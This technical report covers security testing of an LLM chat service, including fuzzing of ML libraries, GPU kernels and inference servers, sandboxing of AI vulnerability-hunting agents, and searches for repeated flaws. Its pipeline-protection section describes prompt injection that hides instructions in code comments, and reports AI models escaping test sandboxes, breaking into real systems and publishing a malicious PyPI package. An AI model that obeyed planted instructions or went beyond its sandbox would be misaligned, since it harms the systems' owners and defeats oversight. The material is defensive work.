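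Searches by AI agents take too long for either slot. Cloudflare's complete scans of complex repositories take hours, and the longest took just over 14. The company therefore runs large scans periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper systems for individual changes. Czarniak would also reserve the large scans for important components whose failures are easy to recognise, such as C and C++ code that crashes visibly. In the chat service, those components are the GPU kernels and the code that reads adapters and images.

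The remaining triggers are events rather than dates: new releases and drivers, new advisories, and better tools, including a better model for the agents. The schedule below is a reasonable first attempt for the chat service.

| Trigger | What runs | What it can afford |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the company's code or settings | Affected fuzz targets and saved reproducers | Ten minutes, mostly without a GPU |
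| Each night | All fuzz targets, corpus pruning, and small models on GPUs | About eight hours on a shared pool |
| A new engine, driver or dependency version | The nightly tests on the new combination, then a full-size model | A day on a production-type server, before deployment |
| A new advisory | An inventory check, then a search for similar code | A few hours, starting the same day |
| A new model or prompt for the agents | A trial on one reserved repository, then a sweep | Several hours for each repository, with a fixed spending limit |

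### GPUs, model files and combinations of settings

Much of the chat service can be tested without a GPU. The gateway, the adapter checker and the request-parsing code run on ordinary processors, and queuing them behind tests that need scarce hardware would be wasteful. ClusterFuzz machines already take tasks from platform-specific queues, but the platforms are operating systems, so the team would have to add a GPU queue itself. ClusterFuzz also has what Google's *Glossary* calls a job type, a set of environment variables that specifies how to run a program and where to find its builds. The job type is a natural place to record the engine version, driver and feature settings for each test.

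A runner can switch vLLM versions in seconds by starting a different image, but switching drivers means reinstalling software on the host and usually restarting it. The simplest arrangement is to keep most GPU runners on the production driver and one or two on the next version.

Fetching a large model can use up a short test's time limit before the test starts. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes, which takes nearly two minutes to transfer at ten gigabits a second, and loading it takes more time. Runners should therefore keep local copies of models and check each against the hash in the inventory. Tests should have read-only access to these copies and to any shared vLLM cache, or a hostile test could plant code for the next test to run.

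Most tests can use a stand-in, a model with the same structure as the real one but only a few small layers of random weights. Its answers are nonsense, but that doesn't matter when the test is looking for crashes, memory errors or leaks of another tenant's data. The stand-in has to share the real model's features that determine which code runs. For example, a stand-in without compressed weights would never have called the vLLM kernel behind CVE-2026-53923.

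Tests on small models also miss flaws that appear only at large sizes, such as the truncated integer in that same kernel. Suppose a kernel counts a tensor's elements in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. A small model that processes 512 tokens with 64 numbers each has only 32,768 elements. A large model that processes 131,072 tokens with 16,384 numbers each has 2,147,483,648, one more than the integer can hold, so the count typically becomes negative. The team can test for this without loading a large model by calling the kernel directly on a tensor of that size. At two bytes per element, the tensor takes about 4.3 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU.

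Three engine versions, three drivers and eight features that can be on or off give 2,304 combinations, and testing each for ten minutes would occupy one GPU server for 16 days. A common way to reduce this is pairwise testing, which chooses combinations so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Here that takes about a dozen runs, or two hours. It can miss flaws that need three settings at once, such as CVE-2025-47277. vLLM's maintainers have to accept that gap because they cannot know how everyone will run their software. The chat service's operators know their own configuration from the inventory, and can spend most of their testing time on it and on the one they plan to move to.

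### Protecting the pipeline

An intruder who reached the pipeline's database would find a list of unrepaired flaws in the chat service, many with a working reproducer. OSS-Fuzz has a separate issue tracker because Google wanted to control who could read such reports, and GitHub's tracker did not allow that. The pipeline also holds credentials for the company's source code and for its AI provider. If the agents send code to an outside provider, the provider gets the findings too, and Czarniak recommends a contract that bars it from retaining any of the data.

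Attackers can also get in through the agents by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a source comment or a third-party package that tell an agent to ignore a vulnerability or to send out the contents of its environment variables. Czarniak advises treating the codebase as untrusted input, even when scanning internal code. vLLM has many dependencies where outsiders could hide such instructions. Filters and a second model that screens the text may catch some attempts, but a filter that deleted every comment would also remove information the agents need. It is safer to assume that a malicious instruction will eventually get through and to limit what an agent that follows it can do.

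**Isolation.** Mandiant's guidance calls for strictly isolated containers without administrative privileges, but practical problems can easily weaken that isolation. Cloudflare's hunting sandbox would not start inside Docker until engineers turned off seccomp and AppArmor for the outer container. These Linux protections restrict what a program may ask of the operating system and which resources it may use. Without them, hostile code that escapes the inner sandbox faces fewer obstacles to reaching the host. A team that needs this workaround should put the whole container inside a disposable virtual machine.

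GPU tests need even more care because their containers have access to the host's driver. Each GPU runner should handle one job at a time, on a machine that hosts nothing else of value. It should also clear GPU memory and return to a clean image between jobs.

**Outbound network limits.** Czarniak recommends monitoring where data goes while agents run, so that the team can catch an agent sending internal information to an unapproved destination. Monitoring works better on top of a rule that blocks all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives such a rule for cybersecurity tests, under which the sandbox may connect only to the model's own API and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. In practice, a small proxy outside the sandbox receives the agent's request, adds the key and forwards it. Code inside the sandbox then has no key to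 steal, but it could still send requests through the proxy, which should therefore limit their number and size.

Builds have to download packages, so they should run in a separate step that uses an internal, vetted copy of the public repositories. Tests that split a model across machines also need a network, which should be private, as in production, and deleted after the test.

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

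Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have exposed the problem sooner. The chat service can automate the route check. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox tries to reach a public website, the company's internal networks and the address where cloud machines get their credentials. If any attempt succeeds, the orchestrator does not start the agents.

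The firewall should sit outside the machine that runs the sandbox. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and such an escape might also disable a firewall on the same machine. Anthropic now recommends telling the model in the prompt "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access, because a false claim can lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

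**Least privilege.** Czarniak recommends giving each agent its own machine identity, with a named person responsible for it, and access tokens that expire quickly and work for only one repository and branch. The chat service can be stricter with most of its agents. A hunting agent needs only a read-only copy of the code and no token. Only the program that proposes repairs needs to write to a branch, and a person decides whether to merge each repair. The service should also pin the agents' third-party plugins to specific versions, because an update can make a harmless plugin malicious.

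Agents also need limits on time and on repeated attempts. Czarniak describes an agent that writes a test, fails, rewrites it and fails again until it has used up the budget on one dead end.

Mandiant wants people to attack an agent system before it goes into use. For the chat service, the team could start by planting a harmless instruction in a comment, asking the agent to contact a server that the team controls. If the agent tries and the firewall stops it, the outbound rule has worked, but the team also learns that the model follows planted instructions. The team should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model.

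## Fuzzing machine-learning libraries and running inference servers

The simplest way to fuzz a program is to give it random data and wait for a crash. Most programs reject random data at their first check, so this rarely tests any deeper code. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets further by recording which branches each input takes, using counters that the compiler adds to the program. The fuzzer starts with a corpus of a few sample inputs, called seeds. It repeatedly picks an input from the corpus, mutates it, for instance by flipping some bytes or splicing in part of another input, and runs the program on the result. If the mutated input takes a branch that no earlier input took, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it.

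Suppose an image decoder in the chat service accepts a file only if its first four bytes have particular values, and checks them one at a time. A random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. When a file gets the first byte right, the decoder runs the next check, so a coverage-guided fuzzer detects the newly executed code and keeps that file to modify further. It repeats this for each byte and passes all four checks after thousands of attempts instead of billions.

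### Turning bytes into tensors

Such gradual progress is much harder with functions that take tensors. A tensor library can multiply two matrices only if their number types are compatible and the first has as many columns as the second has rows. Random bytes tend to describe matrices with billions of rows or mismatched sizes, so the library rejects nearly all of them. A nearly valid input fails the same check as a wildly invalid one, so coverage can't guide the fuzzer toward valid inputs.

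*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) presents FlashFuzz, a tool that uses a language model to write a separate fuzz target for each library function from the function's documentation, a template and helper code. The fuzzer still mutates plain bytes, which the fuzz target converts into a valid tensor.

One example is a fuzz target that builds a tensor from the input bytes and passes it to a PyTorch function that computes remainders. The target supports 12 number types and chooses one by taking the first byte modulo 12. Here the first byte is 19, which gives 7, the code for 32-bit floats. The second byte is 10, which modulo 4 gives two dimensions. The next eight bytes give the sizes of those dimensions, 3 and 4, and the 48 bytes after that fill the 12 elements. With this scheme, any string of bytes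 produces some tensor, and small mutations have sensible effects. For example, changing the first byte to 20 turns the elements into 8-bit integers, and changing the second to 11 adds a third dimension.

Some functions have stricter rules for their inputs. An image convolution, for example, requires a filter with the same number of channels as the image, so the fuzz target copies that number from one to the other instead of reading it from the fuzzer's bytes. Without the documentation, the share of valid inputs on PyTorch fell from 65% to 34%. FlashFuzz produced working fuzz targets for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Most of the failures were fuzz targets that did not compile.

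A fuzzer also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a result counts as a failure. Besides checking for crashes, FlashFuzz runs the same input on the CPU and the GPU and flags cases where only one raises an error or the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. PyTorch's developers rejected four reports, in some cases because they considered the difference between devices acceptable.

Qin and colleagues report that FlashFuzz achieved up to 101% to 213% higher code coverage than three earlier tools. On TensorFlow, however, its lead was marginal throughout over one of the three and marginal after three minutes over another. FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs in current versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow, and developers had fixed eight of them when the paper appeared. Checking each suspected bug took 10 to 30 minutes, so checking the 47 that the team reported would have taken roughly one to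 three working days.

The translation also limits what FlashFuzz can find. In the example above, no dimension can be longer than 15, so the largest tensor has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 elements, far too few to overflow a 32-bit element count. The chat service could use this method for the code that reads adapters, but it would need some fuzz targets that allow much larger sizes.

### Memory errors on the GPU

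Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, went looking for flaws at those unusual sizes. Their tool does not use coverage. Instead, they wrote down the rules of each tensor operation as equations and gave them to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations. A convolution slides a small window over an image, and the height of its output is

H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

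where H_in is the height of the image, P the padding added at each edge, K the height of the window, D the spacing between the points it samples, and S the distance it moves at each step. An image 128 high, with P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, gives (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 126. These values are consistent, so GPU-Fuzz can run the operation with them.

A solver tends to return similar answers, usually at the edge of the permitted range. GPU-Fuzz therefore picks one setting at random, excludes the value it just used and solves again. The exclusions accumulate and push the search into combinations that a developer would be unlikely to test by hand.

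Li and colleagues used compute-sanitizer, an NVIDIA tool that checks memory accesses on the GPU, as the oracle and found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Seven were invalid memory accesses. The researchers conclude that most of the 13 were silent, meaning that the program kept running and returned a result with no sign of an error, but they classify only five that way. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed all five. In one case, PyTorch stored a 64-bit count in a 32-bit integer, and a GPU kernel then wrote outside its memory. vLLM's CVE-2026-53923 also came from a truncated integer.

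In four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 memory errors. NNSmith, an older fuzzer that generates whole neural networks, found none, though it reported 293 inconsistencies, mostly numerical. These counts probably include repeats, since GPU-Fuzz found 13 new bugs in total across three frameworks.

GPU-Fuzz needs a lot of preparation. Two authors spent about a month extracting 45 constraints for 13 operations, and the frameworks have hundreds of operations. They tested PyTorch 2.3.1, which is much older than the 2.9.0 that came with vLLM 0.12.0, so the chat service would have to repeat the search on its own version, starting with the few operations that handle images and adapters.

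The sanitizer also misses some memory errors. *CuFuzz* (2026) describes tests in which compute-sanitizer caught writes just past the end of a buffer in the GPU's main memory but missed accesses that landed further away. The tool places a guarded area next to each buffer, so it doesn't detect an access that skips over that area and lands in another valid buffer. Errors inside a single buffer are an even greater concern for the chat service. vLLM reserves memory for the KV cache in large blocks and divides it among requests itself. If a kernel strays from one tenant's part of a block into another's, the access stays within the buffer and the sanitizer doesn't report it. A test build could fill the neighbouring parts with a known pattern and check after each request that the pattern is intact, which would catch stray writes but not stray reads.

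NVIDIA's fuzzer, cuFuzz, is a separate project with almost the same name. In *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026) used it to compare calling GPU kernels directly with running the whole program around them. On nine open-source programs, direct calls found six of 14 GPU bugs and raised 16 false alarms. Many kernels are safe only because other code checks their inputs first, and a direct call skips that check. Running whole programs found all 14, plus ten bugs in code outside the GPU, with no false alarms.

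If the chat service's own direct kernel tests find an overflow, it is therefore only a candidate vulnerability until someone shows that a request or an adapter can get a tensor large enough to cause it past the engine's checks.

cuFuzz found 43 new bugs, 19 of them in commercial libraries, and developers have fixed 40. But it is slow, because recording coverage on the GPU cuts the number of inputs tested per second by 67%. Each of NVIDIA's sanitizers cuts it by another 32% to 66%. The sanitizers also conflict with each other and with the coverage tool, so cuFuzz has to run each in a separate process. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis recommend using the sanitizers only on inputs that take a new path through the code. The chat service should include the sanitizer for uninitialised memory because of the risk of leaks between tenants.

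### Comparing two ways of running a network

Some faults appear only when a program combines several operations. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FUEL, a fuzzer designed to find them. FUEL uses two language models. One reads the outcome of the last test, which may be newly covered code, a suspected bug or an error message, and suggests what to try next. The other writes a small neural network that follows the suggestion. Without guidance, language models keep choosing the same popular operations, so a search algorithm selects some for them, favouring those that FUEL has rarely used or that have led to newly covered code. When a network is invalid, the two models try to repair it. In one run, they repaired 121 of 228 invalid networks.

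FUEL's oracle relies on the fact that PyTorch can execute a network one operation at a time or compile it first to make it faster. Both should give the same answer. FUEL reports a bug if only one of them fails, or if any pair of numbers a (uncompiled) and b (compiled) breaks the rule

|a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |b|

In one published case, the uncompiled network returned −1.7754 and the compiled one −2.3608. The difference is 0.5854, and the rule allows only about 0.0034. PyTorch's developers gave this bug their highest priority, and it received a CVE.

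Yang and colleagues reported 104 bugs, all but six of them in PyTorch. Developers confirmed 93 and had fixed 53, and 14 of the bugs received CVEs. The developers rejected five reports because the numerical difference was too small to matter, and suggested a looser tolerance. A looser tolerance produces fewer reports of harmless rounding differences but also hides small errors.

FUEL takes about 24 seconds per test, which is very slow for a fuzzer, but in a day on PyTorch it found eight bugs with 3,587 tests. NeuRI, which uses no language model, found two with 632,310. TitanFuzz, an earlier tool that also uses language models, covered slightly more code than FUEL but found no bugs. Coverage is therefore useful for guiding a fuzzer but a poor measure of its success, although a one-day trial is little evidence of how many bugs a fuzzer would find over months. FUEL's language models cost about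 39 cents per reported bug, excluding the time people spent on the reports. In a shorter trial, a pair of stronger 2025 models found eight bugs at nearly six times the price of the standard pair, which found six.

Most of these bugs would be ordinary bugs in the chat service, because tenants cannot submit their own network code. The comparison is still worth running whenever the team upgrades PyTorch, on the operations its models need.

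### Faults that leave the server running

A server can fail without crashing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs from the public issue trackers of five engines, including vLLM, and found that 65% caused crashes. That figure includes failures while installing an engine or converting a model file, most of which are crashes that an operator notices at once. Of the 664 bugs that appeared while an engine was starting up or serving requests, 363 (55%) caused crashes, 121 produced wrong output, 93 broke a feature, 53 affected speed or memory use, 30 made the engine hang, and four had no visible symptom.

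A fuzzer that detects only crashes would therefore miss about 45% of the bugs in this phase. The true share is probably higher, since users are more likely to report a crash than a slightly wrong answer. But these were bugs of all kinds, and the proportions may differ among security flaws.

Liu and colleagues also looked at how people recognised bad output when no single answer was correct. Among 102 such bugs, the sign was garbled characters in 37, meaningless text in 20, answers that varied with all randomness switched off in 17, an abnormal length in 15 and endless repetition in 13. A script can check for garbled characters, length and repetition with very little computation. Those checks would miss a fluent answer that is wrong because the server mixed up two customers' data, an error that can only be caught by comparing the output with the expected answer.

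### Several requests as one input

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for running servers, and reports tests on vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference engine. GRIEF sends only valid requests and looks for faults that arise when they overlap. Its basic input is therefore a trace, a list of timed events. In an invented example, tenant A sends a long prompt at 0 milliseconds, tenant B sends a prompt with the same opening at 5 milliseconds, A disconnects at 30, and tenant C asks for a different adapter at 32.

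Every request in a trace has two labels. One identifies the request, so that a later event can cancel it. The other identifies the prompt text, so that GRIEF can send the same text alone, alongside other requests or with another adapter, and compare the answers.

GRIEF changes traces in three ways:

- A timing mutation keeps the events and moves them. If A disconnects at 4 milliseconds instead of 30, B arrives just as the server is cleaning up after A.
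- An event mutation adds, removes or alters an event, for example by making B cancel its request halfway through the answer.
- A splicing mutation joins parts of two traces and adjusts the times and labels so that the result still makes sense. GRIEF can also choose the parts deliberately, taking one that fills the KV cache and following it with one that puts the server under heavy load.

The rest of GRIEF's loop resembles ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing, except that it keeps traces that cause unusual delays, heavy memory use or suspicious activity in the KV cache, rather than traces that reach new branches.

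After each trace, GRIEF checks for requests that time out, a scheduler that stops making progress, a long wait for the first token, and corrupted text. It also checks that the server stops cancelled requests and releases KV cache memory when a request ends. A busy server can fail some of these checks without having a bug, so GRIEF only queues the failing trace for confirmation.

### Separating corruption from rounding

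To confirm a suspicious answer, GRIEF replays the trace under controlled conditions, with the engine set to choose the highest-scoring token every time. If the replay gives the original answer, GRIEF drops the case. A different answer doesn't prove that something went wrong in the original run, because rounding differences alone can change which token scores highest.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, and their order of addition depends partly on the number of requests in the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes how a different batch can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher, so that the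 rest of the answer follows from a different word.

Such divergences are rare within an answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested thousands of answers from OpenAI's service and found that the divergences clustered at a few positions in the text. It lists batch size as the most common cause and the reuse of cached results as another. This complicates testing the KV cache, since correct reuse can also change an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of GPUs also matter, and that 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all of the variation. Production servers usually use 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time.

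GRIEF handles this with a rule based on log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. It finds the first position where the original and replayed answers differ. From the replay's log-probability for the replayed token at that position, it subtracts the replay's log-probability for the original token. If the original token is among the replay's N most likely tokens and the difference is below a tolerance ε, GRIEF treats the mismatch as rounding error. Otherwise it confirms a fault.

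The table applies the rule to two invented cases, with N = 5 and ε = 0.5 chosen for the example.

| | Near-tie | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original token | "quick" | "Friday" |
| Its probability in the replay | 0.39 | 0.0004 |
| Replayed token | "fast" | "Monday" |
| Its probability in the replay | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Difference in log-probability | −0.89 − (−0.94) = 0.05 | −0.03 − (−7.82) = 7.79 |
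| Result | Rounding | Confirmed fault |

In the first case, the two words were almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding error could have changed which one the model produced. In the second, "Monday" is more than 2,000 times as likely as "Friday" in a clean run. Rounding in the last digit cannot explain that difference, so something else must have affected the original run.

Zhao and colleagues call the rule conservative, and it will miss some real faults. If corrupted data changes the model's output from "fast" to "quick", the rule excludes the case, even if the answer goes badly wrong three sentences later.

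A test server running vLLM can also avoid much of the rounding problem by using the batch-invariant setting, which makes the arithmetic independent of the other requests in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test of this approach in which output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second, as soon as a single request needed it. That is too slow for most live services but acceptable for confirming a finding. However, the setting uses different GPU kernels from those in production, so a fault that disappears when the setting is on may have been a flaw in the production kernels rather than harmless rounding.

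### Looking inside the cache, and how often to repeat a test

GRIEF can also monitor how the engine allocates and reuses the KV cache, without examining any answers. For instance, it checks whether two adapters have shared part of the cache that should belong to only one. This can expose a fault before it affects any generated text.

GRIEF files such a structural finding only if the anomaly recurs in at least two thirds of the reruns, rounded up. With three reruns, it must recur in at least two. If a real flaw appears in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing it exactly twice is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and the chance of seeing it three times is 0.3³ = 0.027. The total is 0.216, so GRIEF would file the flaw about 22% of the time and drop it otherwise.

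More reruns make this worse. With nine, the anomaly has to recur six times, and the chance of that falls to about 2.5%. The rule effectively selects for anomalies that happen most of the time. This is reasonable for a research team that wants to send developers reproducible reports, but it can discard less frequent flaws that an attacker could still exploit by repeating a request all day.

The chat service's team could investigate after a single occurrence of an event that should never happen, such as two tenants with different salts sharing a piece of the cache. A flaw that appears in 30% of runs would show up at least once in ten reruns about 97% of the time. Intermittent flaws still make later bisection difficult, because it depends on knowing whether a given version is good or bad.

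### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues report two CVEs and 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which developers have confirmed. Their results table adds up to only 13: seven cases of corrupted or badly isolated data, four performance problems and two crashes or hangs.

The best-documented performance problem is in vLLM. With eight clients sending ordinary requests, the median wait for the first token was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then began sending valid but unusually demanding requests, one at a time, and the median rose to 18.8 seconds. That median understates the damage, because only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token during the 47-minute attack, compared with 3,618 in the period before it. The server reported no errors, and the wait returned to normal when the attack stopped.

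The demanding request created extra work for the CPU, and the operating system kept interrupting the engine's main loop, on which every request depends. The GPU sat idle during these interruptions, so a long GPU queue was not the only cause. An operator who monitored only errors and crashes would have thought the server was healthy. The chat service should therefore send a small test request every few seconds and raise an alarm when the first token is late.

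GRIEF found an adapter-scheduling crash in SGLang within about two minutes. The scheduler's list of active adapters no longer matched the loaded adapters, and the server process stopped. Every request was valid, and the server had answered other requests successfully between the trigger and the crash, so the cause was hard to identify from its logs. GRIEF had saved the full 53-event trace, and replaying it crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The chat service uses vLLM, but it also mixes many tenants' adapters, so it should be tested the same way.

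### The disputed case of wrong answers

The most alarming result was that vLLM could give fluent but wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues gave it school arithmetic problems, first alone, then alongside a normal request, and then alongside one meant to trigger a flaw in the KV cache. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but in all ten trials alongside the trigger request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63.

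OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks this flaw as disputed and notes that the proposed patch did not fix it. The record quotes an unnamed third party who argues that vLLM may simply have grouped the requests differently and so rounded differently. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, dates the record to April and its latest update to August.

In the experiment's control, a normal request alongside the problem did not change the answers, which counts against this explanation. But batches with the normal request may have had a different shape from those with the trigger. Getting the same wrong answer ten times does not rule out rounding either, because the same batch should round the same way each time.

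Two other details are also consistent with the third party's explanation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the trigger request with unrelated text, the wrong answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. They infer that the trigger disturbs the server's state without passing on its own content. That is possible, but rounding would produce the same result. In the baby-outfit problem, the right and wrong answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other has "24 multiplied by 2". A model could easily score those two wordings almost equally, and if it did, GRIEF's own rule would classify the case as rounding.

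Repeating the experiment with vLLM's batch-invariant setting would help to show whether batch-dependent rounding caused the wrong answers. If the answers still differed, rounding could not be the reason. Until then, the slowdown and the crash are much stronger evidence for GRIEF than the wrong answers.

### How far the results carry over

GRIEF has had only a limited trial. Zhao and colleagues ran it for eight hours on each of two engines, using a server with a single GPU. They tested a model with 0.5 billion parameters and used an 8-billion-parameter model only for the arithmetic problems. The results are therefore weak evidence about models split across several machines, or about flaws that appear only at large sizes. The researchers also did not compare GRIEF with another fuzzer or with replaying a busy hour of ordinary traffic, which might have found some of the same faults, so it is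 hard to know how much the mutations and feedback contributed.

For the chat service, a simpler isolation test would avoid the question of whether rounding caused a difference between answers. Each simulated tenant puts a random 20-character code in its prompts, and the test searches every answer for other tenants' codes. Rounding might change "fast" to "quick", but it will not produce another tenant's code. This test detects only direct leaks of text, so the team would still need GRIEF's KV cache checks and its comparison of answers for subtler corruption.

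## Searching for repeats of a known flaw in other code

A new advisory gives the team a more specific starting point than fuzzing does, because it describes a mistake that developers made and often links to the fix. Other developers may have made the same mistake in code the company runs, so an advisory can be useful even if it concerns a product the company doesn't run. Attackers can read it too, so it makes sense to start searching on the day it appears.

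Machine-learning infrastructure is well suited to searches for repeats of a known flaw because developers copy code between projects and often reimplement the same functions when they don't.

### ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread by copying

In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its models. Llama Stack passed messages between processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, using a function called `recv_pyobj` that unpickles whatever arrives. Llama Stack did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could connect could run code on the server. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) describes how Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference software.

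| Project | Public record | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050, October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165, May 2025 | Left the old V0 engine as it was; the newer V1 engine is unaffected |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254, May 2025 | Added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455, June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
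| SGLang | No CVE at the time | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No CVE at the time | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

Copying explains at least part of the spread. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky gives no evidence of copying for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently. A search for text copied from vLLM could have found the flaw in SGLang, but it might well have missed it in the others.

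Lumelsky lists the vLLM flaw as fixed because V1 had replaced V0 as the default, but the maintainers did not fix the flaw in V0, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025).

In March 2026, CERT/CC published a notice about vulnerabilities in two more SGLang modules, again caused by pickle. Orca Security, whose researcher had found both, counted more than 20 places in SGLang that unpickle data, in modules that different teams maintain.

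### How much the projects have in common

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, measured the repetition more broadly. They collected 688 GitHub repositories of reusable AI software, more than half of them frameworks for building agents, and 251 vulnerabilities made public from January 2024 onwards. Of these vulnerabilities, 232 had public records detailed enough to show how an attacker could trigger the flaw. The researchers grouped those by what the code did and the type of flaw.

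Resource exhaustion in serving interfaces was the largest group of flaws found in more than one project, with 16 vulnerabilities in four projects. Access control bypasses accounted for 13, also in four projects. Server-side request forgery accounted for 11 in seven projects, and unsafe deserialisation while loading models accounted for nine in five. The chat service's engine has had most of these types of flaw before.

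These counts show that projects have the same kinds of flaw in the same kinds of code, but not that any two flaws share a cause. Several of the 16 could come from one project. All 251 vulnerabilities come from just 18 projects, probably the ones that people examine most.

The evidence that projects rebuild the same functions is also suggestive. Dong and colleagues inferred from file names, without reading the code, that six of seven popular training frameworks could recover from saved checkpoints and that six could connect to vLLM. The number of repositories to search is certainly growing. In the collection, 124 repositories date from 2023, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026.

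### The same flaw in different code

To search for repeats, a team has to decide what counts as one. Dong and colleagues describe a vulnerability by its source (where an attacker's data enters), its sink (the dangerous operation that the data reaches), and the path between them. A variant is a vulnerability in the code being searched that has the same types of source and sink as the known one, and a path that preserves the conditions that trigger the flaw. Implementation details, such as which functions the program calls, may differ.

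The main example starts with CVE-2025-53002, a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a program for customising models. When a user enters an adapter's location in a web page, LLaMA-Factory passes it through a series of functions to `torch.load`, PyTorch's loading function, which it calls without the protection that stops a pickle file from running code.

ms-swift, a separate project that does a similar job, also has a web page that accepts an adapter's location. But its web code doesn't call the loading code. It writes the location into a command and asks the operating system to run it, which starts a second program, and that program calls `torch.load`. The source, the sink and the missing protection are the same as in LLaMA-Factory.

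A tool that compares text would find few matches, because the two projects' code is written differently. A tool that follows function calls would stop at the command, because no function call connects the web page to the loader. A person who understood the first flaw would probably ask where else a user's adapter can reach an unprotected loader, and could trace the adapter through the command.

### How INFRASCOPE conducts the search

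Dong and colleagues built INFRASCOPE to automate that process. One of its three AI agents describes the flaw and the code, another searches for repeats, and the third checks the results.

The semantic modelling agent receives the known vulnerability, including the path from source to sink. It records the trigger, the missing protection, the assumptions about the attacker and the parts of the program involved. It also divides each target repository into modules and labels them from a fixed list of roles, such as "Checkpoint Formats" or "Serving API". CodeQL, a static analyser, identifies the calls between modules.

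INFRASCOPE then averages five similarity scores for each repository and searches the repositories whose average passes a threshold of 0.5. Three of the scores compare descriptions of the software, its uses and its users, and the other two measure the overlap in modules and dependencies. If fewer than three repositories pass, INFRASCOPE searches the five most similar.

Within a repository, the inspection agent reads the modules in three tiers:

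- The first tier contains modules with the same role as those in the known flaw, or with a very similar description.
- The second contains modules that directly call a first-tier module or that one calls directly.
- Everything else is in the third.

If the known flaw were in adapter loading, for instance, vLLM's adapter loader would be in the first tier, the server code that calls it in the second, and the audio decoder probably in the third.

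A long search fills the model's context window, so the agent keeps an inspection memory outside it. This memory records which files the agent has finished, why it stopped, and which candidates it has found or rejected. An ordinary session summary might keep the conclusions but omit the rejected candidates, and the agent could then investigate them again. A second memory holds observations about the repository, such as how data flows through a file, for use in later searches for other flaws.

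The verification agent checks each candidate against the code and gives one of four verdicts. "Exploitable" means the weakness follows the known pattern and supports a concrete attack. "Conditionally exploitable" means an attack works only if the input meets stated conditions. "Library risk" means the project depends on something dangerous but currently exposes no path to it. "Non-exploitable" covers the rest, including candidates that an attacker can't reach or that an effective protection blocks. If the code looks exploitable and the agent can set it up safely, the agent also tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated container.

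### What the search found and missed

The evaluation used eight known vulnerabilities and 20 repositories. INFRASCOPE reported 31 candidates, 24 of which the researchers judged to be real. They compared it with Claude Code and Vulnhalla. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received the same known flaws and could also use CodeQL. Vulnhalla, a tool from the security company CyberArk, uses a language model to filter CodeQL's results. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's reports that were real, and recall is the share of 69 real flaws it found.

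| | INFRASCOPE | Claude Code | Vulnhalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| False alarms | 7 | 39 | 16 |
| Precision | 77% | 39% | 38% |
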